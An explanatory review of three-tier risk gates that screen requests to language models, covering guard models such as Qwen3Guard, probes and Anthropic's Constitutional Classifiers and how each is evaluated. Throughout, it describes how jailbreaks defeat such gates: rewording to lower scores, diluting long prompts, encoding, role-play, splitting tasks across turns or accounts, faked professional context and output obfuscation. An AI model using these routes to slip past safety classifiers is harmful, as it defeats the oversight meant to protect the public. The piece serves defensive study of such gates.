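# How well traffic-light risk gates for AI requests withstand jailbreaks

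## What a traffic-light gate is and how it can fail

A traffic-light gate is a system that sorts requests to an AI model into three tiers by risk. The model answers green requests, while the gate restricts, reroutes or further checks amber ones and blocks red ones. AI companies place such gates around large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that helps a student with chemistry or a programmer with a bug could also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The companies also train the models to refuse harmful requests, but that training fails often enough that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give its weakness as their reason for putting a separate monitor on Google's Gemini models.

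A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system give an answer its safeguards should withhold. When a model has a gate around it, a jailbreak has to get past both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the gate assesses the content as permissible and a judge finds that the response meets the attacker's harmful goal. An attack therefore fails if it passes the gate but the model refuses, or if the model gives a harmful answer but an output filter blocks it.

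The argument for a middle tier is that many requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends depending on who asks and why. A software maintainer and an attacker, for example, may use identical wording to ask for a program's flaws. A gate that can only allow or block must either help the attacker or refuse the maintainer, whereas an amber tier gives the operator a third option.

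### One score, two thresholds

Let x stand for a request, or for a request together with the model's reply. A classifier, which is a model that scores text for risk, assigns x a number s(x), with higher numbers for greater risk. The operator picks two thresholds, t1 < t2, and the tiers follow:

- green if s(x) < t1;
- amber if t1 ≤ s(x) < t2;
- red if s(x) ≥ t2.

Lowering t1 moves requests from green to amber, and lowering t2 moves them from amber to red. If the two thresholds are equal, the amber tier disappears and the gate becomes an ordinary filter.

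Kramár and colleagues use a similar rule. Their score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) instead of the text itself. Requests with low scores pass, requests with high scores trigger a flag, and those in between go to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower measured error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything.

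The definition assumes that s(x) rises with severity, which is not always true. Most guard models, which are language models trained as classifiers, learn from examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Their score is therefore closer to a degree of confidence that a text is unsafe than to a measure of how bad it would be. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 4,000 prompts and replies in five tiers of severity, and tested guard models on it under strict, moderate and loose definitions of "unsafe". Even with the cut-off retuned for each definition, the F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) fell from the best definition to the worst by 15.7% for BingoGuard and by 19.2% for Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a middle label. An operator who moves a threshold to make the gate stricter may therefore not get the gate they intended. The tiers themselves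 are also open to dispute, since a language model's draft labels for the benchmark matched the human annotators' labels on 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the replies.

"Traffic light" is a loose description. Stackpole, in *A framework for assessing AI risk*, reports a lawyer's red, yellow and green scheme for sorting companies' uses of AI, not individual requests. Gates on requests and replies have from two to five tiers. Many guard models have two. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for AI agents (models that act through software tools), has three for each action the agent proposes. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and Ding and colleagues use five tiers. More tiers do not always mean more outcomes. Ding and colleagues divide their five at a single point, so every text is either allowed or disallowed.

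### Where a gate can sit

An input gate scores each request before the main model starts processing it. Blocking a request at this stage saves the main model's computing time and prevents a harmful reply that a later check would have to catch. But the score is based only on the request. Wang and colleagues note that input gates may struggle with attacks that hide harmful content in harmless-looking text.

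A gate on the output scores the reply, which must contain what the attacker wants in some form for an attack to succeed. The user has to wait while the gate works. To reduce the delay, the gate can score the reply as it streams to the user and cut it off when the score crosses a threshold. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys how AI companies screen traffic, describes the trade-off in checking the stream in chunks: a larger chunk either holds the reply back for longer or lets more of it reach the user before the check.

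Some gates score the prompt and reply together. A list of quantities is hard to judge without the question it answers, and a worrying question may have received a harmless reply. Gates can also score whole conversations, but this takes more computing.

The gate can also be a probe inside the model, which reads the model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. But developers must train a new probe for each model, and they need access to the model's internals. A company that builds its product on another firm's model through an online interface can't use a probe because it has no access to the activations.

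Operators often combine these positions. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the usual arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where the inner filter screens the prompt, P, and the outer filter screens the model's output. They count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both filters and the final output still serves the harmful goal.

### What amber can do

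The mildest amber response is a limited answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes training models to help as far as they safely can instead of refusing outright. For a dual-use question, this can mean a partial reply without actionable steps. The main model learns to leave out the dangerous part, so no separate gate is needed.

Another response is fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes automated monitors that route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic similarly sends flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes those requests as blocked. Fable 5 doesn't answer them, but Opus 4.8 still may, so the outcome for the user is amber.

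A gate can spend more computing on doubtful cases by running a second check. In SafeHarness, a language model labels each proposed action safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the software converts the labels to fixed risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. Uncertain actions go through a further check of whether they were caused by the user's legitimate intent or an attacker's planted instruction. Each score only represents a label, so the operator can't use the scores to make fine adjustments.

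An identity check relies on information outside the text. It is the basis for trusted access, in which a company applies looser gating to users whose identity or purpose it has verified. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk and intended use before approving them for its Daybreak programme.

Last, the operator can keep records and respond to suspicious activity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can study and counter jailbreaks. For its most cyber-capable models, OpenAI may temporarily limit a user's access while it reviews suspicious activity.

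### Five ways to fail

The most direct attack lowers s(x) while leaving the harmful request intact. An attacker can do this by trial and error, or more systematically with an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.58% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed only 2.41% when they applied publicly known jailbreaks to such requests, perhaps because those techniques leave odd-looking text. It missed 42.46% of the requests that another language model had rewritten to read naturally. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the classifier, missed 20.65% of these rewritten requests.

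Length alone can have the same effect. The simplest probe computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) and takes the average:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Here x_j is the activation at token j, w is a set of weights the probe has learned, and n is the number of tokens. One harmful passage in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens barely changes the average. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but then a high score on any one harmless passage can cause a false alarm. One probe of that type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Better designs largely avoided both problems. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts.

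A gate can also fail because it interprets a request differently from the model it protects. Classifiers are usually smaller than the main model and trained on less varied material, so a request that is encoded, spelled unusually or translated into a language with little training data may be unrecognisable to the classifier but still clear to the model. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, describes a related weakness in the model's own training, which may leave it able to understand a request but not to recognise it as prohibited. Classifiers can also differ greatly from one another. For one family of obfuscated requests, Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2% to 5% of inputs, whereas o3, a reasoning model from the same company, flagged 97% to 99%. A probe reduces the mismatch between gate and model because it works from the model's own representation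 of the text, but it can still misjudge inputs unlike those in its training data.

Splitting works because a gate scores one thing at a time. Suppose a harmful task breaks into pieces x1, …, xn. Each piece can satisfy s(xi) < t1 even though the pieces together would score above t2, and adjusting the thresholds won't help much if ordinary users ask for every piece every day. A milder form spreads the task over a single conversation that starts innocently and escalates. A gate that scores the full conversation may catch this, but with more difficulty. The probe that missed 8.58% of single requests missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks. If the pieces arrive from different accounts, even scoring each full conversation won't catch the task, because no single conversation contains it.

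A gate can also fail when it scores the text correctly but the decision depends on a false claim. Anthropic writes that legitimate high-risk dual-use work differs from harmful work in its context, meaning who does the work and under what authorisation. A user can make up that context. Some of these claims are flimsy, and a model can learn to detect the intent behind them. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained three models to state the intent behind a request before answering it, and the success rate of one automated attack fell from between 88% and 99% to between 19% and 40%. This works where the wording shows traces of the harmful aim. It doesn't work against a plausible false professional role, because an honest security tester and an impostor may write the same text. The obvious answer is to verify the role outside the conversation, but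 an attacker can then forge an application or borrow an account.

The remaining failure occurs when the gate correctly places a request in amber but the amber response still helps the attacker. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched sets of requests in which the task stayed fixed and the apparent intent varied. Some abstract answers were still unsafe, and small paraphrases could change the kind of response a model gave. OpenAI's paper on safe completions reports that the method improved safety on dual-use prompts and made the remaining failures less severe. Both findings can hold because average safety can improve while a model still responds inconsistently to similar versions of a request, and an attacker needs only one version that works.

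Fallback to a weaker model can also fail, because it protects only against requests that the weaker model cannot fulfil. After researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that the bypass exposed little of value, but it also means that fallback to Opus 4.8 would have withheld little.

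For this reason an attacker need not always reach green. Let G and A be the probabilities that a request lands in green and in amber, and let g and a be the chances that the attacker obtains the withheld content there. The overall chance of success is

G·g + A·a

and red adds nothing to it. If amber means only that the operator keeps a log, then a equals g for the moment, and t2 is the only threshold the attacker has to beat. With thresholds at 0.6 and 0.9, say, a request that scores 0.95 must shed a little over 0.05 to reach amber, against more than 0.35 to reach green. If amber means a good second check, a is small and the shorter trip buys much less. There the incentive reverses, since the stronger classifier receives only what the cheap screen passes up to it, and a score below t1 avoids it entirely.

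### Counting failures

Red-teaming, or authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses, produces findings that vary widely in severity. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Its more modest aim for Fable 5 is that any jailbreak should be either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce.

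The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the withheld content as judged by a stated grader. This rate depends a good deal on the grader. Yeo and colleagues had a language model rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. In one of their tests, on a Llama model defended by extra prompting, the attack success rate was 32% and the mean rating was 7.0, so the answers not counted as successes still averaged about 5.6. A lower cut-off would have given a much higher attack success rate for the same answers.

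The defenses that attackers faced matter just as much. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice because they tested models without the filters used in real products. Wang and colleagues accordingly measure the share of attacks that get past the gate separately, regardless of what the model then does.

A per-attempt success rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but the formula shows how logging can help. If the operator uses the logs to close an account after ten attempts, the chance falls below 10%.

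A traffic-light gate can make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A miss is a harmful request that the gate lets through, and a false positive is a harmless request that it restricts or blocks. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can affect a very large number of people.

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, each from a different user, and 100 of them are harmful. The operator can choose between a lenient and a strict pair of thresholds for the same classifier.

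| Invented figures | Lenient (t1 = 0.6, t2 = 0.9) | Strict (t1 = 0.3, t2 = 0.6) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests in green | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful requests in amber | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful requests in red | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless requests in green | 989,900 | 949,900 |
| Harmless requests in amber | 9,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmless requests in red (wrongly blocked users) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The lenient gate has 20 misses and the strict gate 5 if the amber response stops every attacker, or 40 and 20 if it stops none. A strict gate with a useless amber tier therefore has as many misses as a lenient gate with a perfect one. The strict gate also wrongly blocks ten times as many users, and more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong, compared with about 94% for the lenient gate. Counting amber as well, the strict gate restricts or blocks 40,000 more harmless requests to avoid 15 misses,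 or about 2,700 for each miss avoided.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a judgement that depends on what a miss can lead to. To set their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. Applied to the invented traffic, that weighting makes one miss about as bad as 1,000 false positives, and it favours the lenient gate as long as the amber response works. An operator who fears a single catastrophic answer may reasonably adopt a safety margin instead, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

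False positives also affect some users more than others. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a past breach or to review code for weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on those questions less weight than missed attacks, so their thresholds allow more false positives on security work than on anything else.

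## Qwen3Guard: a guard model with a middle label

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models trained to label each prompt or reply safe, controversial or unsafe, with controversial as the amber tier. Alibaba's Qwen team released it with the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Anyone can download the models and use them to screen the prompts and replies of their own model. An operator who uses the labels unchanged has no thresholds to set, but has to decide what each label should lead to.

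"Unsafe" covers content that is harmful in most settings, and "safe" covers content that is harmless in most. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which application's rules apply. For example, Ding and colleagues note that X permits consensual adult content if it is properly labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. The Qwen team calls its three labels severity levels, but it defines the middle one by disagreement over harmfulness, so controversial content isn't necessarily moderately dangerous.

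### Where the middle label comes from

Few texts in the training data were clear examples of "controversial", so the Qwen team produced the label from disagreements between classifiers. It started with more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models, and proceeded as follows:

1. Split the samples into two halves, A and B.
2. Train models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some lean towards "unsafe" and others towards "safe".
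3. Let both kinds label B, and mark every text on which they conflict as controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped correct labelling errors, which raised average F1 by roughly half a point to a point. The report is inconsistent about step 2. It first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then says that the stricter model is the one with extra safe examples.

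In practice, "controversial" marks texts whose verdict flips when the training mix changes. Policies probably often differ on these texts, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

### Whole texts and single tokens

Qwen3Guard-Gen is a language model that reads a complete text and outputs a safety label, the category of harm and, for a reply, whether the main model refused. An operator who wants to check a reply while it streams has to resubmit the growing text repeatedly, and the computation required rises steeply with length.

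Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this by attaching two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One scores the user's prompt when it is complete, and the other scores each token of the reply as it appears, without reprocessing the earlier text.

To train the second classifier, the Qwen team had to find the token at which a reply became unsafe or controversial. It cut each reply off after every token and had several language models continue it. A token became the boundary if Qwen3Guard-Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, and a larger model, given only the text up to that token, also classified that text as unsafe. Every token from the boundary onwards took the label of the whole reply. In the team's tests, a reply counted as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that one wrongly flagged token would not stop it.

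The streaming version's average F1 is about two points lower. Human annotators marked the first bad sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well on 569 samples that included the main model's long, untidy reasoning, where it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

### Strict mode and loose mode

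Most test sets have only two labels, so anyone who scores Qwen3Guard on them must fold the middle label into one of the others. Strict mode counts controversial as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The usual measure is F1. Let TP be the number of harmful texts the guard flags, FP its false positives and FN its misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

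A guard that makes no errors has an F1 of 1, usually written as 100. F1 does not count harmless texts that the guard correctly passes, so the same guard scores lower when harmful texts are rarer.

The Qwen team reports these scores for the largest version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, with 8 billion parameters:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aegis (prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 88.9 | 85.6 |
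| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| RTP-LX (English prompts) | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| RTP-LX (Arabic prompts) | 88.4 | 43.5 |

Switching modes changes the score by 15 points on Aegis and by 14 points in the opposite direction on ToxicChat. On Arabic prompts, the score changes by 45 points. Scores on replies change less, and the largest gap on any English reply set is 6.3 points, on SafeRLHF. The Qwen team suspects that the makers of some test sets let borderline prompts through because the model may still answer safely, while others want to block the prompts themselves.

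An operator can't choose the right mode based on language either. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival guard model, loose mode averages 87.1 and strict mode 78.9. On Arabic, loose mode scores 91.1 and strict mode 80.8, the reverse of the result on RTP-LX.

Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode scores better on each test set, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers. With one mode throughout, the average across the same seven sets is about 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard model.

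The Qwen team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the middle label. Across the seven English prompt sets, the better of strict and loose mode scored higher than this version on five, tied on one and scored slightly lower on one. The worse mode scored lower on all seven. On Aegis, for instance, strict mode scored 90.9, loose mode 75.3 and the version without the label 86.1. So the middle label helps operators who know which policy they are enforcing, but choosing the wrong mode gives worse results than having no middle label.

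### A severity score instead of labels

Some operators will want to draw the line between safe and unsafe somewhere other than the two places Qwen3Guard's modes allow. Ding and colleagues built FlexBench to test this. The benchmark has five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict definition counts only benign texts as safe, the moderate definition adds the low tier, and the loose definition adds both the low and moderate tiers. Half of the texts are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so the unsafe share is 50% under the strict definition, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one.

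Their own guard model, FlexGuard, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. They had a strong language model score texts against a written rubric, then rescaled the scores to fit the texts' original labels, with safe texts between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 30 and 100. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce the scores and the reasoning behind them, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right category and scoring close to the target. An operator can take a threshold from the rubric (20, 40 or 60) or choose the one that gives the best F1 on a small labelled sample.

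The table gives F1 on FlexBench's prompts. The last row is simple arithmetic for a guard that flags everything.

| Guard | Strict definition | Moderate definition | Loose definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, threshold retuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, threshold retuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
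| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

The decline along a row overstates how badly a guard copes with a new definition, because the score also falls when unsafe texts become rarer. Retuned Qwen3Guard's 19.2% fall is a drop of 16 points from strict to loose. A guard that caught 83% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones under both definitions would still fall from 83 to about 71. Comparisons within a column do not have this problem.

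For the third row, Ding and colleagues ignored Qwen3Guard's labels and set a threshold on the probability behind its verdict. This gained less than half a point over the better mode under the strict and loose definitions, and about four points under the moderate one. A continuous number therefore adds little by itself. FlexGuard adds training on severity, and its lead over retuned Qwen3Guard grows from 1 point under the strict definition to 11 under the loose one.

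Their ablation, which removed parts of the training, also supports this. A model trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 across the three definitions, and one trained on continuous scores drawn at random around those labels averaged 64.6. Training on rubric scores adjusted to the labels raised the average to 77.9, and the full method raised it to 81.8.

However, FlexGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same kind of rubric that FlexBench's annotators used, while Qwen3Guard was built around a different policy. Some of the competing models also seem to have been tuned badly. After retuning, WildGuard, an older guard model, scored 54.55 on replies under the moderate definition, the same as a guard that flags everything. With its ordinary output, it scored 77.5. Qwen3Guard's ordinary loose mode also scored higher on replies than its retuned threshold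 did under all three definitions, and it came within half a point of FlexGuard under the moderate one. On public prompt sets with fixed labels, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode both averaged 84.0.

### Ordinary test sets and attacks

All of these scores come from fixed collections of text, some of which include jailbreaks, but not adaptive attacks on Qwen3Guard. The same is true of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which tested Qwen3Guard and other guards on 7,232 public prompts in partnership with NVIDIA, which also makes guard models. Real attackers can adapt, and because Qwen3Guard's weights are public, they can refine their attacks by trial and error on a private copy, where no operator logs the attempts.

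*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) came closer to measuring resistance. It tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, most from public collections and 145 newly written. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% (give or take about 8 points) on the new ones, the largest drop of any model tested.

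Young suspects that Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training, but admits he can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder to judge. One of his examples only asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard could reasonably allow that. Nearly all of the new prompts called for a refusal, which favours guards that flag a lot. The two guards that scored highest on them, at about 50%, correctly passed only about 65% of harmless prompts, against 91% for Qwen3Guard. The study is also a single-author preprint, and the rows of its dataset table do not add up to the stated total. The drop is too large for these problems to fully explain, but the exact figure of 33.8% deserves little weight.

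*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard had a recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.84, so it missed about 134 of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 14 of the harmless conversations. Its F1 was 0.51, against 0.84 for the system developed by the researchers' own company, Highflame. The researchers therefore had an interest in the result, but the failure is plausible for a guard trained largely on individual prompts and replies.

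Neither test was adaptive. *DARWIN* (2026) reports a 99.7% attack success rate against Qwen3Guard for an attack that evolves in response to defences, but it also introduces a competing guard model. No group without its own guard to promote seems to have run an adaptive test yet.

### What the middle label adds to security

The security argument for a middle label, "controversial", is that it identifies some of the close calls that a two-label guard would not show, so they can be given an amber response. The Qwen team demonstrates one such response by connecting the streaming version to CARE, a framework that rolls back a flagged reply and steers the main model towards a different continuation.

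Neither of the two standard modes has an amber response. In loose mode, an attacker only has to get a request labelled "controversial" for it to pass. Strict mode blocks those requests, but it also blocks harmless ones that get the same label. Strict mode is the one that loses 14 points on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The published F1 scores therefore describe two ordinary filters, and don't show how well a gate would work if it treated the middle label as amber.

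Answering that would require knowing how many of the attacks not labelled "unsafe" are labelled "controversial" and how many "safe". Young's accuracy figures don't include this split because he sorted every verdict into refuse or allow. A continuous score would let an operator widen the amber tier to catch more of these attacks, but it could also help an attacker who can see it. Ding and colleagues warn that people could probe FlexGuard's decision boundaries and recommend rate limits, monitoring for systematic probing and human oversight of borderline cases.

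The Qwen team's method for creating the middle label gives reason to expect that Qwen3Guard will label many attacks "safe". The team labeled a text "controversial" when classifiers trained on the same half of the data disagreed about it. But these classifiers can all misclassify a well-disguised request as safe. Qwen3Guard then learns to label such requests "safe", so they skip any second check reserved for controversial texts.

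## Constitutional Classifiers: from separate filters to a two-stage check

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They cover far fewer topics than Qwen3Guard, but there is much better evidence of how well they withstand adaptive attacks, because hundreds of people have tried to bypass them for money. The first version, from early 2025, could only allow or block. Its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026 and gives doubtful exchanges a second check, so these exchanges form an amber tier.

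### The first system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a constitution, a plain-language list of what Claude may and may not write about. One example in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's blog post on the work, is that recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not. The team turned the list into training data as follows:

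1. Have a language model without safety training write requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Remove any refusals that slipped in.
3. Translate and paraphrase the texts, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Describe known jailbreak techniques to the model and have it write new attacks.

They then trained two classifiers on the results, adding a pool of harmless text to keep false positives low. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new examples without labeling texts by hand.

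The input classifier scores only the prompt, and the output classifier scores only the reply. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate crosses a threshold. But Sharma and colleagues found that 117 of 10,000 replies to attacks had already revealed harmful information by the time the classifier reacted.

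### A prototype, an update and a public challenge

Human red-teamers attacked only a prototype of this system. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers using a marking scheme, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

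None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the team counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. One report had seemed to show a complete success, but the team traced the result to a software fault that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could run a general chat service with that many false positives, so the result shows how well such classifiers can resist attack when false positives hardly matter.

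For a second version covering chemical weapons, the team used smaller models as classifiers, added many more harmless categories to the constitution and reset the thresholds. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude's own training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. Compute costs rose by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic notes is not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a gate that has to separate harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry.

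In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included encoding the text, role-playing and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

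Anthropic replies that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could investigate users who kept setting them off and fix the weakness. The first point is persuasive when the attacker lacks expertise. The second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack, which is hard if the jailbreak never sets off a classifier.

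### Why Anthropic counts universal jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of the first bounty. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025).

Sharma and colleagues' case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps. They illustrate it with a process in which one failed step ruins the whole. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they give an attacker a 60% chance of the full answer and a 40% chance of the half answer. The chance of completing a step is then

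0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%, without the classifiers and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, with them. Over five steps, the chances are 77% and 27%. The argument is therefore strong if attackers need help with dozens of steps but fairly weak if they need help with only a few, in which case Willison's objection stands. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and point out that a real person could recover from some errors by asking again.

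### What separate filters miss

Anthropic continued to pay for attacks, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack found in further testing of the separate filters.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model put them back together. The input classifier may not recognise the request in pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its reply so that it looks harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier never reads. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but that safeguard fails if the attacker can also hide the instruction.

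These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

The team built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the exchange every few tokens as the model writes. A coded reply is easier to recognise next to the instruction that set up the code, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. The classifier needed no special training because the team gave their existing input classifier the replies as well.

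The researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute, however, because a larger model now read the replies.

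### A cheap first stage

The team reduced the compute needed by using a cascade: a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In an early version, both stages were separate language models. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the Claude model the user is talking to.

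The probe takes the activations from all of the model's layers at each token and computes a weighted sum. During training, the team averaged this over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/16) Σ (w·x_k + b), for k from t − 15 to t

Here x_k stands for the activations at token k, and w and b are learned. The short window largely avoids the dilution from averaging a whole prompt and the false alarms from relying on a single token. In use, the probe keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

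Training such a probe has a further difficulty. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by

exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ)

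where the sum runs over all scored positions and τ, which they set to 1, controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless to the probe get almost no weight, so it can score the innocent opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight. This suits a gate that can cut a reply short on a single high score.

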